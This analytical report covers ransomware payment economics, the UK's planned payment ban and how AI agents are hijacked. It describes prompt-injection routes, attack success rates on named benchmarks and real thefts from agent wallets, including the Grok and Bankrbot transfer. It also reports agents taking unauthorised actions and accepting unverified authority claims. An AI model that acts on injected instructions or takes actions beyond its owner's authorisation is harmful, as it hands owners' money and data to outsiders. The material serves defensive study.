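| GuidePoint, in Hinton | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 | Most milder cases; the sample is only 29 |
| Chainalysis, in The Record and Infosecurity Magazine | 2025 | 28% | Median $59,556 | Payments it has not yet linked to a gang |
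| Sophos | Early 2025 to early 2026 | 48% of victims with encrypted data | Not compared here | Organisations outside the survey |
| FinCEN, in Atlanta Fed | 2024 | Not counted | $250,000 or less in about 60% of incidents | Payments that no institution reported |

The Sophos figure looks out of line because it covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries and found that attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks. If nobody else paid, the share of victims who paid across all attacks would be 0.56 × 0.48, or about 27 per cent, close to the Chainalysis figure. Some victims of pure data theft surely paid too, so the share in the survey is probably a little higher.

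The medians differ more. Coveware's is nearly seven times that of Chainalysis, probably because victims that hire a specialist negotiator are larger than average and in more serious trouble. Coveware's figures also vary widely between quarters. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its median rose from $150,000 to $400,000 while its average fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million. A few very large payments, several from law firms, had inflated the earlier average.

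Yearly totals are even harder to interpret because they grow as more payments are identified. Chainalysis first reported about $820 million for 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million. Its 2024 total had grown from $813 million to $892 million. The reported 8 per cent decline compares the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024, whereas the first counts for the two years show a slight rise. FinCEN's total for 2024 was $734 million, a third less than in 2023. That is 82 per cent of the revised Chainalysis figure for the whole world, although FinCEN relies on reports made under US law, so the worldwide figure may well be too low.

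The long-term decline in the share of victims who pay is better supported, especially for stolen data. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in early 2021, when the CL0P gang stole data from more than 100 organisations through Accellion's file-transfer product. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate for data theft alone was 19 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. It fell to 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose slightly in the third, an increase Coveware regards as ordinary variation.

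Victims have good reason to doubt extortionists' promises of deletion or secrecy. When police forces took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and the names of the victims. Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group revealed the names of several law firms that had paid it for secrecy.

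Such cases lower p in the formula. V is often small as well, because a company that has lost personal data usually has to notify regulators and customers whether or not it pays. Coveware's owner sells backup software and benefits when companies restore from backups rather than pay, but GuidePoint also found that the share of its clients who paid fell within a year, from 50 per cent of 18 cases to just under 21 per cent of 29.

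### More attacks, and attempts to estimate the harm

Attacks have not declined even though a smaller share of victims pay. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and GuidePoint counted 2,760. A gang's income depends on the number of victims as well as the share who pay. Victims who refuse still suffer the disruption. In the Sophos survey, recovery cost an average of $1.7 million per incident.

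*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, to estimate how AI changes the total damage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 10 gangs making 20 attempts each, with a 5 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the total would be $40 million.

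The team asked nine security experts to estimate the numbers for one scenario and used language models as simulated experts for the rest. The estimates covered how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and by much more if the model could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

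The estimates are weakest where they convert a benchmark score into a number of attacks. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts tended to predict smaller increases than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their "current" AI dates from 2025, so their estimates for more capable models may now be more relevant.

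### Taking money or demanding it

*The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity* (August, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes how digital currencies moved attackers away from older kinds of attack and towards ransomware. Before then, a criminal who broke into a company had to find something a third party would buy. Once criminals could easily collect payment from victims, they could make money from files that were worthless to anyone else.

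Agents that hold payment credentials may reverse part of this shift. If the invoice agent in the office building can send $50,000 to a new account, an outsider who hijacks it can take the money without the firm's agreement. A demand would alert the firm, which could ask its bank to freeze the account. The firm might also refuse to pay, as victims do in about four in five of Coveware's cases. Theft avoids both problems, which fits the reported cases in which attackers used hijacked agents to take cryptocurrency and demanded nothing.

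An attacker who controls a heating system or a hospital's appointment service cannot steal it as they could steal money. They can only disrupt it or demand payment to stop. A thief can copy records and try to sell them, but many business records matter far more to their owner than to anyone else. Extortion is therefore a more plausible motive for hijacking an agent that runs equipment or manages data than one that makes payments.

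Even there, the owner of a disrupted machine may get it working again before any bargaining ends. In the office building, where the caretaker can turn the valves by hand, V is only the cost of an hour or so without heating. Damage already done, such as a burst pipe, adds nothing to V.

This objection seems right for most equipment that people can still run by hand. It is weaker for organisations that have dropped their manual procedures, or where even a short interruption endangers someone. The history of ransomware is also a reason for some caution, because good backups should have made V small for many companies that paid anyway. Coveware expects some ransomware gangs to return from data theft to disruption because fewer victims now pay for silence, though it does not connect this forecast with AI agents.

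### The case for banning payments

The company in the earlier example might save money by paying $500,000, but its calculation leaves out the cost to later victims. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, an economic study of firms that face repeated attacks, starts from the premise that each payment encourages attackers and raises the risk for every firm, including the one that paid. Laszka and colleagues cite research finding that concessions to terrorist kidnappers led to substantially more kidnappings, and they expect ransomware payments to have a similar effect.

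A ban makes paying less attractive by adding a likely penalty to the ransom. It also gives attackers less reason to target a group of organisations if they know that none of them can pay. On 3 December 2026, the UK government announced a ban for the public sector and critical infrastructure, including hospitals, councils, schools, power stations and transport hubs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets.

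As of early December 2026, the ban is still a plan. The government intends to include it in a National Cyber Action Plan that month and to put it into law through the National Security Bill. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026), citing the BBC, adds that the ban will also cover extortion over stolen data alone, with fines for organisations that pay.

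The plan is narrower than the Home Office's January 2025 consultation proposal, which combined the targeted ban with compulsory reporting and a "payment prevention regime". Under that regime, victims outside the banned sectors would have had to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block illegal payments. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) found no mention of this regime in the December announcement. Only medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, within 72 hours of discovering them and again after 28 days. They will disclose a payment only after making it.

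### Objections to a ban

Many objections to a payment ban concern whether attackers would notice it. At a workshop that RUSI, a London defence think tank, held in early 2025, some of the 38 participants argued that most attackers take whatever victims they can find. They also thought that UK victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total, so losing their payments would barely reduce gangs' income. Martin asked the government how a ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no reply. The government does not intend to publish its list of critical infrastructure, although any attacker can recognise a hospital or a school.

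Another objection is that gangs will turn to private companies outside the ban. In the 2017 simulation, attacks on one group fell when another became more profitable. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the first. A ban will protect hospitals or push attacks towards private firms only if attackers choose their victims carefully, and in that case it could do both.

The hardest case is an organisation that cannot recover on its own. Laszka and colleagues asked whether victims who pay should be penalised, and noted the moral dilemma when patients or power supplies are at risk. In TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*, negotiators at the security company Sygnia said that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive threats, and that politically motivated attackers would not care about it. The Home Office acknowledged that its proposals could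 place a heavy burden on small businesses without insurance or specialist help. The December plan partly addresses that concern by leaving small private firms outside critical infrastructure free to pay and setting aside £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses.

In the Sophos survey, 72 per cent of the local and state government bodies with encrypted data paid the ransom, the highest rate of any sector, so a ban could change what such bodies do. That figure covers many countries and may not describe British councils.

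It is also unclear how the ban would treat a hijacked agent. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software that criminals use to encrypt or steal data. Someone who takes over a heating agent through a misleading email and demands money to give back control may have used no malicious software and taken no data. The wording of the bill will determine whether a school could legally pay that person.

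### Sanctions and insurance

Some ransom payments are already illegal in the UK because they would break sanctions. The government has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Enforcement has been slight so far, and Martin writes that the authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions until 2026. It can also be hard for victims to know whether a payment would break sanctions, because gangs seldom name the people who will receive the money.

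*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which drew on interviews with 65 professionals, found that insurance can make victims either more or less likely to pay. A policy that reimburses the ransom reduces what paying costs the victim, while one that provides specialists to restore systems quickly lowers V and so weakens the reason to pay. Insurance does not appear to make payment automatic, since many of GuidePoint's clients have cover and only about six of the 29 paid.

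## How agents are hijacked, and how often it works

An extortionist must first take control of the agent. They often don't need to break in, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text that someone else wrote. Developers have made this kind of hijacking much harder since 2025, but measured success rates still range from almost zero to more than half, even for a single model.

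### One stream of text

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should come next. In an agent, a surrounding program assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and whatever those tools return, with special markers showing where each part begins. The model uses the same mechanism to process the user's request and a stranger's email returned by a tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only the markers distinguish the parts.

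Conventional programs can keep different kinds of input apart, but agents hold trusted and untrusted text in one memory. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, identifies this lack of separation as the reason agents are vulnerable to prompt injection.

A harmless mistake can happen the same way as an attack. Suppose the manager of the small office building asks the agent to summarise the minutes of a tenants' meeting, which include a reminder from one tenant to another to book the large meeting room for Thursday. The agent could take the reminder as an instruction and book the room, even though nobody wrote it for the agent or intended an attack.

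The model first produces a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, to open the file. The program runs it and adds the minutes to the sequence, marked as coming from a tool. The model then predicts the next step. Usually that is a summary, but the reminder resembles the many requests the model was trained to carry out, and the list of tools includes a calendar. The model may therefore produce a second tool call to book the room. The program makes the booking because the call is in the right format and the agent has permission to use the calendar. It cannot detect that the minutes prompted the call. The program then adds the confirmation to the sequence, and the model may report the booking to the manager as part of the job.

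An attacker does the same thing on purpose, and the agent may control a bank account or heating valves instead of a calendar.

Developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. This makes an unwanted tool call less likely, but text in those results can still cause one. An agent also can't ignore everything it reads. The invoice agent has to take the amount and account number from a document that an outsider wrote.

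### Three routes to an agent's access

The most studied route is indirect prompt injection, which works as in the example. The outsider only has to put the text somewhere the agent will look. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data without any action by the user. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as noted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's test results at release.

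Attackers can also hijack an agent through its tools or memory. The model reads what a tool returns, so anyone who has tampered with the tool can add text to the model's input. By tampering with LiteLLM, TeamPCP gained a similar position between companies and their models, but used it to steal credentials. Other software on the same computer can also misuse an agent. The security company Manifold discovered one of the four July attacks that Constantin described, in which any browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

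Stored memory matters to an extortionist because it can stay corrupted after the material that corrupted it is gone. Baek and colleagues describe how content from an outside tool can remain in an agent's memory and lead to an unauthorised action much later. A firm that deletes a suspicious email and restarts the agent may therefore leave the corrupted memory in place.

The remaining route is to steal credentials from the server that runs the agent, which attracts attackers because the server has access to many other systems. The Drift and JADEPUFFER thefts were similar, and would have happened even if the model had resisted every misleading email. The success rates below cover almost only the first route, so they leave out part of the risk.

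### Early tests and the meaning of success

AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, became a standard way to measure hijacking. It simulates an office system, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. Its more than 900 tests each pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and put the attacker's text where outside material would normally appear. A program then counts the agent as hijacked only if the agent has carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money, and not if it has only said it would.

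WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that browse the web, counted partly and fully successful attacks separately. Agents began to do what the attacker wanted in up to 86 per cent of cases, but completed the attacker's goal far less often, and many weren't competent enough to finish the job. Their incompetence protected their owners in 2025, but it becomes less protective as agents get better at long tasks. It also protects payments better than some physical systems, because a half-completed payment moves no money, while a half-completed change to a heating system may still leave the building cold.

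Two of AgentDojo's creators later used it to test automated attacks. On 80 pairs of tasks, Hofer and colleagues compared a method that needs a copy of the model's internal values with one in which a second language model rewrites the attack after seeing the agent's response. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the first method succeeded in 24.1 per cent of cases and the rewriting method in 45.2 per cent. Against GPT-5, the rewriting method succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts, and in 30 per cent of cases when allowed four attempts. The two GPT-5 figures cannot describe the same attempts, because four attempts at 5 per cent give at most a 20 per cent chance of success, so the 30 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how much repeated attempts help.

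Attacks developed on the small models worked on tasks they were not designed for, but did not work on GPT-5. An attacker may therefore need to practise on the target model itself. Anyone can do that by buying access, unless the developer notices.

### What the 2026 tests found

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from the results. Anthropic used a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan had chosen these attacks because they worked on several models. They are meant to make agents do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making unwanted payments.

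In September 2026, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in this benchmark succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most others.

Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through practice. Other tests covered agents that use a browser or operate a computer through its screen. Results for Fable 5.1 varied greatly.

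| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | At least one success | With extra injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
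| Operating a computer by its screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks prepared on an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The extra safeguards inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, another filter checked the agent's actions.

Much of the variation comes from the attacker. The fixed benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote for other models, while Shade had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios Anthropic then used for the test. The effect of the attacker is clearest for Claude Opus 5, whose attack success rate in those scenarios was 2.68 per cent against the earlier Shade attacker and 90.93 per cent against the stronger one.

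Anthropic considers the Shade tests harsher than real life, because criminals rarely know exactly how a target has set up its agent and 200 attempts might attract attention. That is a reasonable objection to using 57 per cent as a forecast. But a criminal could buy the same agent product, practise on it in private and send the victim only the attack that worked. The fixed benchmark may be too mild for that kind of attacker.

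A request to one model may also be handled by another. Anthropic's filters pass requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the older model handled about 64 per cent of the requests to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was among them. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The 57 per cent figure therefore probably greatly understates the new model's resistance, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the filter decided which requests each model received.

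More capable models are not always safer. Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of 19.47 per cent against the stronger attacker, far below that of Opus 5. Success rates also depend on the type of task, and that effect varies between models. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

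Results also go out of date as testers find new attacks. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September it was 4.8 per cent, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also started running the test with its filters on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

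A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily a better test. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that thousands of recorded attacks may be the same one repeated, and that training on more of them had left agents easier to hijack. Gray Swan removed duplicates from its benchmark. In the academic work reviewed by Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated search to improve them, but researchers tested defences mainly against attacks written by hand, so a defence can look strong without having faced an attacker that adapts.

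Other developers and security companies also publish figures, but they use different tests. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections and 99.99 per cent of direct ones, where the attack is in the user's own message. The 2.87 per cent failure rate for indirect injections is higher than Anthropic's 0.1 per cent, possibly only because OpenAI used harder attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks, and lists ransomware as a possible goal of the attackers. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models fail.

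### Small rates over many attempts

A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each attempt to hijack an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent after 10 attempts, 9.5 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. At 2.87 per cent, the failure rate that OpenAI reported, the chance passes 50 per cent after 24 attempts.

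The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed. This is often wrong for repeated attacks on the same agent. Suppose an attacker targets ten agents, and attempts succeed half the time against one of them and never against the other nine. The average success rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each agent would succeed at least once against 99 per cent of agents. But the attacker would succeed against only one agent in ten, however many attempts they made.

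Published results follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99 per cent after 100, which is far too high, evidently because some scenarios were much harder than others.

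The formula works better when success is very rare. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs on the fixed benchmark, or 0.07 per cent. From that rate, the formula predicts 0.7 per cent after ten attempts and 1.0 per cent after 15, which match the figures Anthropic reported. With so few successes, hardly any can come from the same scenario, so differences between scenarios have little effect.

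In the browser test with safeguards, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.27 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes in that many independent attempts. The real uncertainty is larger, because the attempts came from only 110 scenarios and the testers had prepared the attacks against an older model.

If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula instead gives too low a figure.

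Criminals can also make one attempt on each of many victims. If an email has a 0.1 per cent chance of hijacking any one agent, sending it to 1,000 firms gives one success on average. If the firms all use the same model, the average is unchanged, but most such emails will tend to hijack no agents and a few will hijack many. Since an email costs almost nothing to send, the attack may still be worthwhile.

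### Whether developers can remove the weakness

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models will not solve the problem. They reject the usual view of hijacking as instructions hidden in data. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to remove, and the request is legitimate only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

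Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the circumstances, including who is asking and on what authority. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker who gives the agent a false account of the circumstances can make a harmful action look appropriate.

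They support this with a short proof. Suppose an agent cannot tell a manager's real approval of a payment from one an attacker has made up. Because it has the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, p. It therefore pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. An agent that pays only 10 per cent of the false requests would also refuse 90 per cent of the genuine ones.

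The proof is correct, but it applies only where the two situations are indistinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such pairs exist in every use of an agent. They also say that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. The invoice agent compares each bill with the orders on file, so it can tell a false bill with no matching order from a genuine one, provided that the attacker cannot alter the orders.

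The proof doesn't depend on language models. A human bookkeeper who received the same email and could not telephone the manager would face the same choice. The proof shows that training cannot make up for missing evidence, not that models will always confuse a document's text with their owner's instructions. It also leaves out how often false requests arrive and how much harm each mistake does, which an owner needs to know. A firm might sensibly let its agent accept an unverified approval for a $20 taxi fare but refuse one for $20,000.

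Experiments in the same paper tested whether current agents fail in this way. An email assistant was allowed to read messages but not send them. In 150 scenarios, a fixed set of misleading emails made it send a message 0.67 per cent of the time. A second model then wrote new emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases. Repeating the fixed emails 45 times would have succeeded in only about 26 per cent of cases if the attempts were independent. The second model's first email already worked in 61.4 per cent of cases, so better writing accounted for more of the increase than persistence did. The best emails also worked on other models without changes, at rates from 63.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

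Hijacking was easier in this test because the attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, and because those instructions told the assistant to act without asking the user when it judged an action appropriate. Asking the user is the simplest check, and many firms would require it for a payment. The test also involved sending routine emails, and an agent might be more careful with money.

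Some of the failures had little to do with deception. In a separate test of 4,200 pairs of emails, an open model, Llama 3.3, sent a message without permission in 54.0 per cent of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8 per cent when it made no such claim. A version trained to resist injection did worse, at 88.2 per cent with the false claim and 85.1 per cent without it.

Agents carried out fewer unauthorised tasks when users gave clearer instructions. When one message combined an authorised task with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised task in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. Once the user had stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This is good evidence that owners can prevent some failures without waiting for better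 models.

Anthropic says its newer models are far more resistant to prompt injection. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The company had reported no successful attacks on it in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's late-September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The May experiments included none of these models, so the 96.7 per cent figure may greatly overstate how easily an attacker could mislead one of them.

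Agents have become harder to hijack, at least with the attacks in these tests. On one version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. On the later version, it fell from 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 to 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers might never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder.

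But a model that resists known attacks may still fail to recognise a false claim. In a separate behavioural audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, accepted authorisation claims it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The audit did not test emails from outsiders, but it suggests that a model can improve on an injection benchmark while accepting unverified claims more readily. Existing benchmarks may also miss the problem because, as Wang and colleagues found, they mostly use tasks that the user has fully specified at the start. A defence can then score well by ignoring outside material that a real agent would need. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that depend on such material, and none was secure, useful and fast at once.

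Better training could therefore make mistakes like the room booking very rare, since the model has the information it needs to avoid them. Training can do much less for an agent that pays new suppliers because an email says the manager has agreed. That agent needs a check outside the model, with the manager or against the firm's records.

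## Agents that hold money: demonstrated hijackings and losses

Outsiders took real money through AI agents in 2026, mostly cryptocurrency. In one case the thief returned most of the money, and in another a company promised to cover the losses. Where an agent keeps its money largely determines whether anyone can reverse a payment, and also affects whether a criminal has anything to bargain with.

### Who can reverse a payment

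An agent can pay with a stored card, through a bank's software interface, or from a cryptocurrency wallet. It can also place orders in a trading account.

| How the agent holds money | Who can reverse a payment | Main difficulty for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The card issuer, if it accepts the customer's dispute | Proving that the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Bank account | The banks, if they stop the money in time; the customer's bank may also have to give a refund | Refund rules written for payments that people make |
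| Cryptocurrency wallet | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | Finding the recipient and persuading them |
| Trading account | Usually nobody, once a trade is complete | Buying back at a worse price |

Card disputes are harder to settle when an agent made the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate and still not link the charge to the instruction. The shop may have checked only that the agent had permission to use the account, which the user could have granted weeks earlier. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would make some agents keep records of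 their actions but not expressly require companies to link their records.

The UK has two routes to a refund for bank payments, and neither clearly covers a hijacked agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* considers a very small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster who tricks the agent into paying the wrong account. Banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but this business had authorised the agent to pay invoices. It might still argue that this permission never extended to a payment like this one. A scheme introduced in October 2024 covers customers whom a fraudster deceives into sending money, but its definition refers to deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software.

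Victims of cryptocurrency theft have no bank they can ask to reverse a payment. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that a completed transfer on a public blockchain, the shared ledger that records such payments, is final. Whoever can sign with a wallet's key in practice controls the money in it. Some exchanges and token issuers can freeze stolen funds they recognise, but only if the thief has not already moved them on.

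Owners can also try to recover a loss from the company that provides the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a firm that pays $200 a month for its agent could claim at most $2,400, even if the agent had sent $50,000 to a thief.

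Hua and colleagues propose that providers deposit money in advance. An independent checker would pay it out if the agent's records showed that the agent had broken a stated rule. In their tests, the system found a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent when the agents kept better records. Fortune (2026) describes a similar proposal and reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, has warned firms about agents that exceed their users' authority.

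### Losses from cryptocurrency wallets

The best-documented theft through a hijacked agent involved two AI systems, Bankrbot and xAI's chatbot Grok. Bankrbot, the agent of the trading service Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok's account had one, so anyone who could influence Grok's posts could also influence what happened to its wallet.

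On 4 May 2026, an outsider used a hidden instruction to make Grok request a transfer, and Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the outsider's wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, although the tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at $200,000.

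Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner, although Grok was only passing on what the outsider had written, so the outsider did not need to steal a key or find a flaw in the blockchain software. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but Bankr's developers dropped the block when they rewrote the program. The outsider had also been able to widen the wallet's transfer powers without anyone at xAI agreeing to it. Bankr has since added a stricter block and a setting that stops replies on X from triggering transactions.

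The attacker returned about 80 per cent of the money. The remaining fifth, about $30,000 at the lowest valuation, was still in dispute. According to BeInCrypto, a group in the DRB community said that he offered to return the money only after people had found out who he was. The community would not have had that leverage over an attacker who stayed anonymous.

Two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its users' wallets. It paused transactions and promised to reimburse everyone, as BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reported. AMBCrypto's *Bankr deactivates 14 wallets that were compromised in an attack* put the losses at $150,000. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reported that Yu Xian of the security company SlowMist had linked wallets containing $440,000 to the attacker, though some of that money may have come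 from elsewhere.

Xian thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But Bankr advised the victims to abandon their wallets because the attacker might have their keys. If the attacker had the keys, they didn't need to mislead an agent, so this incident is weaker evidence of hijacking than the first.

An agent called Lobstar Wilde lost a larger sum on paper without anyone hijacking it. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet containing $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave it 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who asked for money.

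*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, traces the loss to a software crash. The crash forced the agent to start a new session, in which it could read about its earlier gifts but no longer knew about its large token holding. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly that amount of the token and then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them all. The stranger's story about a sick uncle was probably invented, but the agent had meant to give only the small sum. A limit on the size of a single transfer would have prevented the loss and worked just as well against an attacker.

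Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000. The recipient sold them within 15 minutes for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large amount. The recipient returned nothing, but the publicity then increased trading in the token, and the agent's share of the fees helped lift its wallet above $300,000.

Criminals have also begun trying to rob agents without choosing a particular victim. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the cryptocurrency traps Zscaler found were on live websites that any agent might visit.

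Newer models resist many of these attempts. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models as wallet agents on ten tasks, six of which contained a trap. Claude Opus 5.5 fell for one, a deposit into a fraudulent service. The smaller Claude Haiku proposed the same deposit and, by its own account, tried to follow two other malicious instructions before a safety filter stopped it. Separate transaction checks blocked the deposit. Each model attempted each task only once, and the testers told the agents they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

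### Invoices and bank transfers

There seems to be no comparable public loss involving an agent connected to an ordinary bank account, but fraudsters are trying to cause one. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw an invoice scam that carried one message for people and another for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for around $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers. It mentions no victim who paid.

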